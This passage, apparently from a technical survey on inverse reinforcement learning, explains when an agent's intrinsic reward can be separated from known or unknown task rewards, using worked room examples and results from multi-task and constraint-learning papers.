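| One environment | r(s,a) | One number per state |
| One environment with a known deadline, meeting the conditions of Cao and colleagues | r(s,a), fixed over time | A constant |
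| Two environments, rank 2\|S\| − 1 | r(s,a) | A constant |
| Two environments, lower rank k | r(s,a) | 2\|S\| − k numbers, including the constant |
| n environments, rank n\|S\| − 1 | r(s,a) | A constant |
| Same dynamics, two discount factors, passing the discount test | r(s,a) | A constant |
| Any number of dynamics, one discount factor | r(s,a,s') | At least all potential shaping |
| Same dynamics, two discount factors, passing the discount test | r(s,a,s') | A constant, and how each average reward divides among next states |
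| Any number of environments with an exogenous variable | r(s,a) | At least one number for each value of that variable |

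## How known task rewards measure the intrinsic part

Observing behaviour under new dynamics or discount factors reveals only the total reward, but an observer who also knows the task reward can subtract it to find the intrinsic reward. Amin and colleagues develop this idea in their theory of "repeated inverse reinforcement learning", where the observer knows the task reward R in every task but not the intrinsic reward θ.

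### What all possible tasks could reveal

In this theory, a computer program, the learner, acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each task consists of an environment and a task reward R, both known to the learner. All tasks share the same states, actions and discount factor, but the starting point, the dynamics and R may differ. The person cannot write down the intrinsic reward θ, but can recognise poor behaviour and demonstrate the best. The person always acts optimally for θ + R, unlike the soft-optimal agent of the earlier sections. Both rewards depend only on the state.

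If the learner could watch the person in every possible task, it could determine θ up to an additive constant. To see why, suppose two candidates θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and set the task reward to R = −θ′. A person whose intrinsic reward is θ′ then earns zero total reward in every state and has no reason to prefer any behaviour. A person whose intrinsic reward is θ earns θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. If the environment lets the person either stay in i or move permanently to j, staying is a mistake under θ but not under θ′.

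The theory grew out of work without task rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let an experimenter change only the dynamics. The experimenter then can't determine the scale of the reward, because the reward functions θ and 2θ lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh compare this to the choice between counting in dollars and counting in cents. The experimenter also can never rule out a constant reward, which fits any behaviour.

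A known task reward R fixes the scale of the intrinsic reward θ, because doubling θ while R stays the same changes how the person trades one against the other. It also stops zero intrinsic reward from fitting any behaviour, because a person with no intrinsic reward would just pursue R. Only the earlier of the two papers leaves the scale undetermined, although Cao and colleagues say that both do.

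### Finding θ by halving

A learner that can choose its tasks needs very few of them. Amin and colleagues pick a reference state and set its intrinsic reward θ and task reward R to zero, which fixes the free constant. In every other state, one action keeps the person there and the other moves them to the reference state, which they can never leave. The person therefore stays in state s if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Each demonstration shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s), and the learner chooses the next R(s) to halve the range of values θ(s) could still take.

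In the two-room example, suppose A is the reference state and the door is one-way, so the person can leave B but not return. Suppose also that company in B is worth 0.3, and the learner is given only that its value is between −1 and 1.

| Task reward in B | Total in B | The person | What the learner concludes about θ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | stays | between 0 and 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | between 0 and 0.5 |
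| −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | between 0.25 and 0.375 |

The learner in effect increases the task reward that the person loses by staying in company until the person leaves. After n tasks, the midpoint of the interval is off by at most 1/2ⁿ, so seven tasks bring the error below 0.01. Reaching accuracy ε takes O(log(1/ε)) tasks. This number does not depend on the number of states, since a single task can test a different loss in every state at once.

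Without task rewards, Amin and Singh have to express each state's reward relative to the other states. Their experimenter first finds the best and worst states by pairwise comparison. It then lets the person choose between staying in a given state for certain and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. This takes O(log(d/ε)) environments for d states and places every state on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In a building with only two rooms, the experimenter can learn from this scale only which room the person prefers.

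Both procedures assume that the experimenter can change the environment at will. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) makes the more realistic assumption that the experimenter chooses from a fixed list of dynamics.

### Tasks that the learner does not choose

The learner usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues study this case, and their guarantees hold even for the least helpful sequence of tasks. In each task the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's value is within ε of the best possible, the person accepts it. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour.

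The learner's method describes a policy by a list of numbers x, where x(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. The value of the policy is then the sum of (θ(s) + R(s)) x(s) over all states, written (θ + R)·x. The learner keeps all the values of θ that it still considers possible inside an ellipsoid, which has one dimension for each unknown reward. It takes the centre c as its guess and follows the policy that is best for c + R. Suppose this policy has shares x and turns out to be a mistake, and the person demonstrates shares x*. Then

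(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0

The first line holds because the person's behaviour is better by more than ε, and the second because the learner's own policy looked at least as good under its guess. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The task reward cancels out, leaving a constraint on θ alone. This constraint places θ on one side of a cut through the ellipsoid's centre, so the learner can discard the other half. The learner then finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half and uses its centre as the new guess for θ.

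With d unknown rewards, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The cuts never remove a candidate that is within ε/2 of θ in every state, so the volume cannot shrink forever. Comparing the initial volume with the smallest possible one shows that the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, or O(d² log(d/ε)), however many tasks nature sets. For ten unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 1,570.

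No method can avoid mistakes altogether. Amin and colleagues construct a sequence of tasks that test one state at a time, with the task reward R set so that, given everything the learner has seen, the total reward in that state is equally likely to be positive or negative. Any learner will then be wrong about half the time until it has narrowed down every reward separately. This gives a lower bound of Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes. For the same ten rewards and tolerance, their proof guarantees only that a learner will make at least about a dozen. The number for the best possible method lies somewhere in the wide range between this lower bound and the upper bound.

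If the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, d is the number of features rather than the number of states, which makes the guarantee more useful in large environments. The guarantee is weaker when the person shows single runs instead of complete behaviour. The person then objects to a particular action and demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong, since a run from the start might never reach that state. The learner has to average over many corrections before each cut, and the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

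### Why few mistakes do not reveal θ

A learner can stop making mistakes without knowing θ. If nature repeats the same task forever, the learner needs at most one demonstration, which it can copy from then on. But it learns no more about θ than an observer who sees one task in one environment.

Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the learner's guess is within ε of θ in every state. But when nature chooses the tasks, the learner cannot ensure that this condition is met, and a long run without corrections does not show that it has been. A car that has driven only on empty motorways may go years without surprising its owner and still have learned nothing about how much the owner cares about pedestrians. The theorem limits the total number of surprises but not their timing, so the first one involving a pedestrian could come at any time.

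### One environment, many task rewards

It is often easier to change a person's task reward than their environment, so suppose the environment is fixed but the learner can choose the task reward R. Whether the learner can find θ then depends on how much control the person has over which states they visit. If every policy spent the same share of time in any given state, no choice of R could change the person's behaviour, and the learner would discover nothing about θ.

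Amin and colleagues measure this control with a number they call the "spread". They list the shares x for each of K policies as the columns of a matrix, leaving out the reference state, and subtract the average column from every column. The spread is the d-th largest singular value of the result, which measures how much the policies differ in the direction in which they differ least. If the spread is positive, there is a sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) task rewards after which the error in every state is at most

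ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread

The proof sets R = −c in each task, so all policies look equally good under the learner's guess. If the guess is far from θ, some policies are suboptimal by more than ε. The theorem assumes that the learner breaks the tie by picking one of these policies, which exposes the error and leads to another cut.

In the two-room example, only the share of time spent in B matters. Starting from A, a person who stays has a share of 0, and one who moves to B and remains there has a share of 1. The bound on the error for these two policies is ε. If the door opened only once in a hundred attempts, the share for the person who moves would fall to 0.09 and the bound would rise to about 11ε. If the door were locked, the spread between the shares would be zero, and payments would give no information about the intrinsic reward.

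The spread is also zero for exogenous state variables such as the weather. No policy changes the share of rainy steps, so the person's behaviour doesn't reveal how they feel about rain, whatever the task reward is.

### What changes for a soft-optimal agent

Let the agent now be soft-optimal with a temperature λ that the observer does not know but that is the same in every task, and let both rewards depend on the action as well as the state. The observer sees the complete policy πᵢ in several tasks with known rewards Rᵢ, the same dynamics and the same discount factor. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives, for each task i,

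θ(s,a) + Rᵢ(s,a) = λ log πᵢ(a|s) + vᵢ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) vᵢ(s')

Suppose we add φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) φ(s') to θ, for any function φ of the state. Every equation still holds if each vᵢ rises by φ, and none of the policies changes. Observing more tasks therefore does not reduce this shaping ambiguity, which leaves one free number for each state.

They do determine the temperature. Subtracting the equation for the first task from the equation for the second removes θ and leaves

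R₂(s,a) − R₁(s,a) = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) + u(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) u(s')

where u is v₂ − v₁. If two different temperatures satisfied this equation, then log π₂ and log π₁ would differ only by a shaping term. Used as rewards at temperature 1, they would lead to the same behaviour. But the formula, with v set to zero, shows that π₁ is soft-optimal for the reward log π₁ and π₂ for the reward log π₂, so the two policies would have to be identical. The temperature is therefore determined as soon as a known change in the task reward changes the agent's behaviour in at least one state.

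### Paying the agent to be in room A

In the two rooms the agent chose the action leading to B 71 per cent of the time, which means log-odds of 0.9. If being in B is worth b more than being in A, the log-odds are 0.9b/λ, so the observer knows only that b equals λ. Now somebody pays the agent 0.5 for each step it spends in A. The difference between the rooms falls to b − 0.5, and the observer sees the log-odds drop to 0.45, or 61 per cent. Dividing one by the other gives

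b / (b − 0.5) = 0.9 / 0.45 = 2

so b = 1, and the observer did not need to know the temperature to find it. The temperature follows, and is also 1. An agent that valued B at 2 and had a temperature of 2 would have made the same choices before the payment, but afterwards it would still have headed for B 66 per cent of the time.

The observer needs this unit to split the total into its parts. Suppose the observer knows that the coffee in B contributes 0.7 to the total b, so the company is worth b − 0.7. If the observer guessed a temperature of 2, the company would appear to be worth 1.3. With a guess of 0.5, it would appear to be worth −0.2, as though the agent disliked it. The payment fixes b at 1, which gives the company a value of 0.3.

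A task reward of 1 for being in A would make the agent choose each action half the time, whatever its temperature. This is the indifference point that the halving procedure searches for. Varying the task reward also tests the model, which predicts that the log-odds fall linearly as that reward rises. If they don't, the intrinsic and task rewards may not simply add together, or the temperature may have changed with the task.

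The method relies on measuring the payment and the coffee on the same scale. If a coin that the observer counts as 0.5 is worth only 0.25 to the agent, the total will be twice as large as it should be relative to the coffee. Payment can also change the motive it is meant to measure, a problem discussed later.

The rival reward from the first section, which gives 0.9 for the action that normally leads to B, shows a limit of using payments to measure intrinsic reward. The table gives the probability that an agent in room A chooses "switch".

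| Agent | Original task | Paid 0.5 for being in A | Door locked, no payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in B is worth 1, temperature 1 | 71% | 61% | 50% |
| Being in B is worth 2, temperature 2 | 71% | 66% | 50% |
| Rival reward, temperature 1 | 71% | 61% | 71% |

An observer who wants to know θ(s,a) up to a constant, in the units of the task reward, needs both kinds of change. A change in task reward, like the payment, tells the two temperatures apart, and a change in dynamics, like the lock, rules out the rival. Both changes can happen at the same time. If the coffee machine breaks on the day somebody locks the door, the observer adds the known difference R₁ − R₂ to the right-hand side of the equations that compare the two environments. If the temperature is known, the rank test stays the same because the matrix has not changed.

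### Why the fixed-environment theorem promises more

According to Amin and colleagues, known task rewards can reveal θ up to a constant in a single environment if the spread is positive. The derivation for soft-optimal agents leaves a free number for each state. The two results are compatible because Amin and colleagues allow only rewards that depend only on the state.

A shaping term φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) φ(s') normally depends on the action, because different actions lead to different states. Adding it to a state-only reward makes the reward depend on the action too, so the state-only assumption rules it out. The exception is a φ whose average over next states is the same under every action. Shaping with such a φ keeps the reward state-only, but it adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given starting state, so the spread is zero. A positive spread therefore guarantees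 that no ambiguity from shaping remains.

For a soft-optimal agent, the state-only assumption removes the shaping ambiguity in a single task if the actions differ enough, as they do in the two rooms. The task rewards then supply only the unit. If the agent never lapses, the learner also uses the task rewards to measure the size of the agent's preference, by changing R until the behaviour flips. A soft-optimal agent's lapses would have shown that size.

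For rules of conduct, which make θ depend on the action, payments in a single environment are not enough.

### Learning a "common-sense" reward for a robot arm

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, applied the additive model to neural networks. They give the example of a household robot. A reward for taking out the rubbish is fairly easy to write, but one for handling delicate objects carefully or not wasting electricity on the way is much harder. They call this harder part the common-sense reward, assume it is the same in every task, and try to learn it from experts whose task rewards are known.

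Their method extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which two networks train against each other. A discriminator tries to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner's policy tries to produce steps that the discriminator takes for the expert's. Glazer and colleagues give each task t its own policy πₜ but use one function f in all the discriminators. The discriminator for task t estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

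exp(f + Rₜ) / (exp(f + Rₜ) + πₜ(a|s))

Since the known Rₜ accounts for the goal of the task, f should only need to capture what the experts have in common. Early in training f is little more than noise, so its weight in the policy's reward starts low and rises as the policy gets better at the task.

They tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, all with the same robot arm. They designed two simple common-sense rewards, one that is highest when the gripper moves at a speed of 0.8 and another that is highest when the sizes of the arm's control signals add up to 3. They trained experts on the sum of task reward and common-sense reward, then checked whether a new agent trained from scratch with the learned f would pick up the same habit.

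When the common-sense reward was learned from a single task, its correlation with the true one was 0.18. The policy trained alongside the discriminator reached the right speed, but a new agent trained with the finished f did not, even on the same task with the same target.

The training procedure probably caused that failure. Glazer and colleagues point out that methods that alternate between updating the reward and the policy do not guarantee that the final reward can train a new agent. Shaping cannot explain the failure, because an agent trained successfully on any reward in the equivalence class would have moved at the right speed in the original task. The low correlation is weaker evidence of failure, since shaping alone could produce it.

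The team trained f on five targets within one task, such as five positions of the drawer, and tested it on new targets and on other tasks. Agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the desired speed on new targets in the same task, but only 20 to 50 per cent in other tasks. The control signals showed the same pattern, with 90 to 92 per cent in the same task and 43 to 63 per cent in other tasks.

If the discriminator fits perfectly, f + Rₜ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. With a temperature of 1, the formula above then gives f as the common-sense reward plus a shaping term built from the value function of the whole task. A reward learned from closing drawers would therefore also reflect which arm positions are promising for closing a drawer, and this would be misleading in another task.

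A single f cannot absorb the value functions of several tasks at once. The team next trained f on six tasks with five targets each and tested it on a task not used in training.

| Agent on the unseen task | Speed (desired: 0.8) | Task success | Control signals (desired: 3) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained with the true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Trained with the learned f and the task reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
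| Trained with the task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Multi-task method that learns the total reward | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned reward closed about three-quarters of the gap between the task-only agent and the expert for speed, and more than four-fifths for the control signals. Its correlation with the true reward on the unseen task was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for the control signals. The method in the last row did far worse even though it was given expert demonstrations of the test task, which suggests that subtracting the known task rewards helped.

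The experiment tests something much simpler than common sense. Both rewards depend only on how the arm moves, whereas care with delicate objects requires recognising which objects are delicate. Meta-World tasks differ in their objects as well as their rewards, so the experiment does not show whether the results came from the change in goals or the change in dynamics. The theory suggests that the dynamics matter, because changing the task reward alone does not remove the shaping.

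### Later work across several tasks

More recent methods share information between tasks in other ways. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), a reward model trained on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer could train agents on two unseen tasks, including closing the door. It learns the whole reward without separating out a part that stays constant. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) does use two parts: a discriminator that carries over what related tasks have in common, and a measure of how far the agent has strayed from expert behaviour, which guides it back. Both parts are learned, so neither provides a known unit for measuring the other.

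In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool data from many agents who act in the same environment but have different, unknown rewards, such as commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. They assume that a few common patterns, mixed in different proportions, can describe how all the agents choose. Data on one commuter can then fill gaps in the data on another, and the most demanding part of the computation grows with the number of patterns instead of the number of agents. With 128 agents, the method ran up to 13 times faster than one that treated each agent separately.

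Their approach resolves both ambiguities by assumption. It fixes the temperature at 1 and requires a certain weighted average of the rewards in each state to equal a known number, which picks one reward out of each equivalence class. This works well if the assumptions are true. But in the two-room example, setting the temperature to 1 for an agent whose real temperature is 2 would halve the apparent value of being in B, and only a known payment would reveal the error.

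## Separating the parts when the task rewards are also unknown

An observer who knows each task's reward can subtract it from the total to find the intrinsic reward. Outside a laboratory, observers seldom know the task rewards. A commuter's reasons for today's trip are as hidden as her general dislike of crowds, and a foraging animal cannot report its goal. If every task reward is unknown, further observation cannot separate the total into task and intrinsic rewards, so the observer has to assume something about how the tasks relate to each other.

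### Why more observations do not help

Suppose an agent carries out several tasks, and its total reward in task k is

r_k(s,a) = θ(s,a) + R_k(s,a)

For any function g(s,a), an agent with intrinsic reward θ + g and task rewards R_k − g has the same total reward in every task as an agent with intrinsic reward θ and task rewards R_k. Behaviour depends only on the total reward, so the two agents behave identically in every task, under any dynamics and any discount factor, and we cannot tell them apart from any record of their behaviour.

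Nothing restricts g, so the second agent could have no intrinsic reward (g = −θ) or no task reward in the first task (g = R₁).

New dynamics help the observer identify the total reward, but they cannot separate it into intrinsic and task rewards. Each further environment for the same task adds |S| × |A| equations and only |S| unknowns, the values of the states. Each further task also adds |S| × |A| unknown task rewards, so the observer never has enough information to separate the two parts. The observer does learn how the tasks differ, because R₂ − R₁ = r₂ − r₁, but cannot tell whether a reward common to all the tasks is intrinsic or part of the task rewards.

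The same problem arises when the shared part is a constraint instead of a reward. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes the reward is known because many combinations of reward and constraints produce the same behaviour. It concludes that learning both would require a way to prefer some combinations over others. The assumptions below are ways of doing this.

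To keep the two problems apart, suppose from here on that the observer knows each task's total reward up to a constant and that the temperature is 1 in every task. These assumptions are generous, because learning each total may take its own set of environments, and the observer cannot measure the temperature without a known payment.

### A condition with no task

The simplest remedy is to observe the agent when it has no task. If R₀ = 0 in that condition, the total reward is θ, and subtracting θ from the other totals gives every task reward.

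The observer can't easily tell whether the task reward is zero. A person told to wait in a room may try to look busy, and an animal in an empty arena may be searching for the way out. If a hidden task reward h remains, the observer's estimate of the intrinsic reward is θ + h, and the estimate of every task reward is too low by h. The observer can't detect this error from the agent's behaviour in the other tasks, because h is one possible choice of g.

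### Averages and medians in four rooms

An observer who never sees the agent without a task can assume that the task rewards average to zero, in which case the mean of the totals is θ. The observer could instead assume that goals are sparse, so that each task gives nonzero reward in only a few states. If more than half of the tasks give zero reward in a given state, the median of the totals in that state is exactly θ.

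The two assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose a building has four rooms, A to D, and the agent can go from any room to any other or stay where it is. Its three errands are fetching coffee from B, collecting post from C and printing in D. The table shows its total reward for each step in each room, with room A set to zero.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
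| Total, coffee | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Total, post | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Total, printing | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Intrinsic reward if task rewards average to zero (mean) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Intrinsic reward if goals are sparse (median) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The medians imply that the agent mildly likes B and mildly dislikes D, and that each errand adds a reward of 0.9 in its own room and nothing elsewhere. The means imply that the agent likes B twice as much, also likes C, and doesn't mind D. Each errand then adds 0.6 in its own room and subtracts 0.3 for every step in the other two errand rooms, as could happen if an employer docked pay for loitering. Both accounts reproduce all three totals.

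The two accounts make different predictions for a free afternoon, when the agent has no task. Every room offers the same four moves, so the probability of going to a room is proportional to e raised to 0.9 times its reward. Under the median account, the agent goes to A 25 per cent of the time and to D 19 per cent, while under the mean account it goes to each 20 per cent of the time. Observing the agent without a task could therefore distinguish the two accounts, which the three errands cannot do.

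If the sparse account is true, the mean is wrong because it includes the average task reward. The errands give an average reward of 0.3 in each of rooms B, C and D, which the observer attributes to the agent's own tastes. More errands of the same kind would not help, but a fourth errand with a reward of 0.9 in A would. The average task reward would then be 0.225 in every room, and because this is only a constant, the mean would give the correct θ. Averaging therefore works if the tasks spread their rewards evenly over the states. An experimenter can sometimes arrange this, but people's ordinary errands rarely meet the condition because they lead repeatedly to the same shops and desks.

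The median fails when tasks share a goal. If the post also arrived in B, two of the three errands would give a reward in B, and the median there would be 1.2 instead of 0.3. Any reward present in most of the tasks, such as a wage or a wish to finish early, would count as intrinsic.

The median also depends on how the observer aligns the totals, each of which includes an unknown constant. Setting A to zero works here because no errand gives a reward in A. If the observer instead set the best room in each task to zero, the medians relative to A would be 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and −0.3 for D, which matches neither account. The means relative to A would not change, because averaging combines the separate constants into one that is the same for every room.

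### Features that belong to one part

Averages and medians treat a reward as a list of unrelated numbers, but an observer who knows what the agent might care about can use that knowledge instead. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a), where the weights are unknown and no feature is a linear combination of the others.

Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to this case. They add d columns for the weights to the matrix for two environments, together with rows requiring that the reward recovered from the first environment equal the weighted sum of the features. The observer can identify the reward exactly if

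rank = 2|S| + d

This applies when no combination of the features gives the same number everywhere. The features then cannot represent an added constant, so the reward's constant is also determined. If some combination gives a constant, the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1 and the reward is identified up to an added constant.

Restricting the reward to a combination of three features let Rolland and colleagues recover it exactly in the 400-state investment model, which had failed the original test. The firm's true reward is sales plus capital after depreciation minus investment, so the three weights are 1, 1 and −1. With these features, the rank was 803 = 2 × 400 + 3. The firm's productivity is still an exogenous variable, which hides some reward changes, such as a bonus for being in a productive year. But those changes are not combinations of sales, capital and investment, so the feature list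 excludes them.

The test applies to the total reward, but the observer can also separate its two parts if they assign one group of features to the intrinsic reward and a separate group to the task reward. A function g could move from one part to the other only if it were a combination of the first group and also a combination of the second. If the features are independent, only g = 0 meets both conditions. An observer who knows the weights can then calculate both parts, even from a single task.

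In the two-room example, the agent gets 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for company, both in B. If the colleague never leaves B, the two features are identical and only the sum of their rewards matters. Now suppose the colleague moves between rooms but stays put on nine steps out of ten, and the agent can see where the colleague is. Let a be the value of a step in the coffee room and b the value of a step in the colleague's company. If the colleague is now in B, going there is worth a + 0.8b more than going to A, where 0.8 is the 0.9 chance that the colleague stays minus the 0.1 chance that the colleague leaves. If the colleague is in A, the difference is a − 0.8b.

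The agent heads for B 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. The log-odds are 0.846 and 0.414, and dividing by the discount factor of 0.9 gives

a + 0.8b = 0.94

a − 0.8b = 0.46

so a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. The observer has separated coffee from company without knowing what either was worth.

The labels, however, come from the observer. If the agent also likes the afternoon sun in B, that liking is included in a, and the observer will mistake it for a taste for coffee. The firm's reward has the same weakness. A manager who enjoys running a large company would put more weight on capital than its resale value justifies. The observer could use the rank test to find that weight, but not to tell how much of it came from the manager's enjoyment. If a feature belongs to both parts, the original problem returns for that feature.

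### A prior over task rewards

Statisticians often handle related problems by assuming the unknowns come from a common distribution. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) treats each task's reward function as a draw from an unknown distribution, and infers both the rewards and the distribution from the demonstrations. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler version that fits a reward to each task and adds a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the mean reward across tasks. This is equivalent to assuming the rewards follow a bell curve around that mean.

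A prior on the task rewards can also separate them from θ, but the split then comes from the prior rather than from the observed behaviour. Suppose each R_k(s,a) is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the observer has a flat prior on θ. Given the totals from K tasks, the best estimate of θ is their mean, with standard error σ/√K. With three tasks and σ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.29, and the observer can reduce it only by adding tasks, not by watching the same ones for longer. If the true distribution of task rewards is centred on some function m instead of zero, the estimate converges to θ + m, and the observer cannot detect the error from any amount of behaviour. If the prior is instead a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails, the best estimate is the median. The averaging and sparsity assumptions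 are thus two different priors on the task rewards.

Gleave and Habryka instead aimed to learn a new task from very few demonstrations. They tested their method on three tasks in a small grid world containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. The rewards for dirt, grass and lava are the same in all three tasks. Of the two metals, the first task rewards only silver, the second only gold, and the third both. With 1,000 demonstrated paths from each of two tasks, the method needed only two paths from the third to find near-optimal behaviour in all five runs. A method trained only on the third task needed at least 50, even in its best run.

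The common part was not enough by itself. With no demonstrations from the new task, every method failed when that task was the first or the second. When demonstrations were scarce, the strength of the penalty also mattered, and the middle of the three values tested gave the best and steadiest results. In the grid, the common part is also only a loose match for an intrinsic reward. Two of the three reward functions value gold and two value silver, so both the mean and the median across tasks would count a liking for gold and silver as intrinsic.

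### Li and Burdick's shared reward

A model closer to the additive one comes from the study of human movement. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, assume that each person has an "inherent" reward r_b(s) for every state, such as the discomfort of a posture. For each task the person changes this reward as little as possible to obtain a task-specific reward r_i(s), and acts on that. Their algorithm chooses r_b and all the r_i together to minimise

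Σ [misfit between r_i and the behaviour in task i + difference between r_i and r_b]

The meaning of r_b depends on the measure of difference. If the behaviour determined each r_i exactly, the best r_b would be the mean of the r_i with squared differences and the median with absolute differences. Li and Burdick also tried the Huber loss, which is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear beyond that. In the four rooms, all the differences are below 1, so the Huber loss would give the mean. If the reward for each errand were 9 instead of 0.9, the mean would overstate the intrinsic reward of B by 3, the Huber estimate would overstate it by 0.5, and the median would be correct. The Huber estimate therefore depends on the units in which the observer measures reward.

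They tested the method on simulated terrain with penalties for crossing hills. The penalties stayed the same across tasks, and each task added a bonus at a different destination. They used up to 16 tasks, with one to ten demonstrated paths each. Sharing a reward across tasks made the learned rewards considerably more accurate, and the Huber loss did best on average. That makes sense when each task changes the reward in only one state, since a few large differences shift a Huber estimate less than they shift a mean.

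Li and Burdick's model includes a common component, r_b, but their experiment does not test it. Their algorithm returns the task-specific rewards r_i, and they measure accuracy by correlating the learned reward with the true one, without reporting whether r_b matched the terrain costs. They do show that pooling tasks improves the estimate of each task's total reward.

They also applied the method to patients with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight on a force-sensing seat in the directions a physician called out. Correlations between the recovered rewards and an ideal reward for each instruction ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. A low correlation could mean that the method failed or that the patient could not move as instructed, so these results provide little evidence about an inherent reward.

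### Low-rank methods

Tran and colleagues, who treat each agent's reward as a separate task, pool the agents' data without assuming a shared reward. For each agent i, they describe how much more likely action a is than a fixed reference action in state s. The logarithm of this ratio is a weighted sum of a few patterns:

log(π_i(a|s) / π_i(reference|s)) = W_i1 φ₁(s,a) + … + W_ik φ_k(s,a)

All agents share the patterns φ, and each has its own weights W. "Low rank" means k is small compared with the number of agents. The method estimates the patterns and weights from all the agents' choices, then converts each agent's fitted behaviour into a reward.

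In one test with 128 agents and 500 observed decisions per agent, Tran and colleagues checked the estimated rewards in states that an agent had not visited but others had. The correlation with the true reward was 0.88 in a driving simulation, 0.53 in a navigation task and 0.78 in a recommender system. A method that treated the agents separately had correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18.

The output is one total reward per agent, with no common component. The shared patterns cannot serve as one, because many different sets of patterns describe the same behaviour. For example, φ₁ and φ₂ could be replaced by their sum and difference if the weights changed to match. An observer could average the recovered rewards afterwards, but this would rely on the averaging assumption again and have the same drawback.

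Even the totals depend on the method's convention that a weighted average of the rewards in each state equals a known number. Suppose the rewards for the two actions in the two-room example must average zero in each room. Then the only reward that fits the behaviour is 0.45 for the action that normally leads to B and −0.45 for the other, which is the rival reward shifted by a constant. The reward of an agent that simply likes being in B does not fit the convention, so the method would misdescribe it. The correlations above do not test for this error, because they compare the recovered rewards with true rewards that had been put into the same form.

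Sometimes the observer doesn't even know when one task ends and the next begins. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies a single agent whose reward changes over time. One of its methods explains the behaviour with as few reward changes as possible. It works backwards from the end of the record, extends each interval until no constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, and then starts a new one. The paper proves that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. A second method looks for rewards built from as few unknown features as possible. An observer could use either method to divide a long record into tasks before applying one of the assumptions above, but both recover the total reward without separating its intrinsic and task parts.

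### When the shared part is a constraint

In the additive model, task rewards can outweigh an agent's principles, so someone who dislikes breaking the speed limit will still break it for a large enough reward. Some principles seem to work more like constraints, which hold however large the reward is, and a constraint shared across tasks can be partly learned even when every task reward is unknown.

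Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that adding a single penalty to every task cannot always represent a shared limit, even if the observer knows the task rewards. Suppose an agent may spend at most a tenth of its time in room D and is rewarded only for being there. If the reward is 0.9, an optimal agent stays in D permanently when the penalty is below 0.9 and avoids it entirely when the penalty is above 0.9. Only a penalty of exactly 0.9 makes spending a tenth of its time there one of the optimal choices. For a task with a reward of 2, the penalty would have to be 2.

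Their method assumes that every demonstration respects the limits, and that each limit caps a cost that is a weighted sum of known features. If two behaviours stay under such a cap, so does any mixture of them, because its cost is a weighted average of theirs. The method therefore permits any behaviour whose features are a mixture of those in the demonstrations, and it looks for the best permitted behaviour in a new task without estimating a penalty.

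The method avoids this ambiguity by being cautious. If no task took the agent to room D, the method would exclude D from the permitted set, whether D was forbidden or the agent just had no reason to go there. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can permit more without risking a violation, unless it has further information about the limits. The permitted set expands as the number of tasks grows. If the demonstrations are optimal and new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, the expected loss from excess caution approaches zero.

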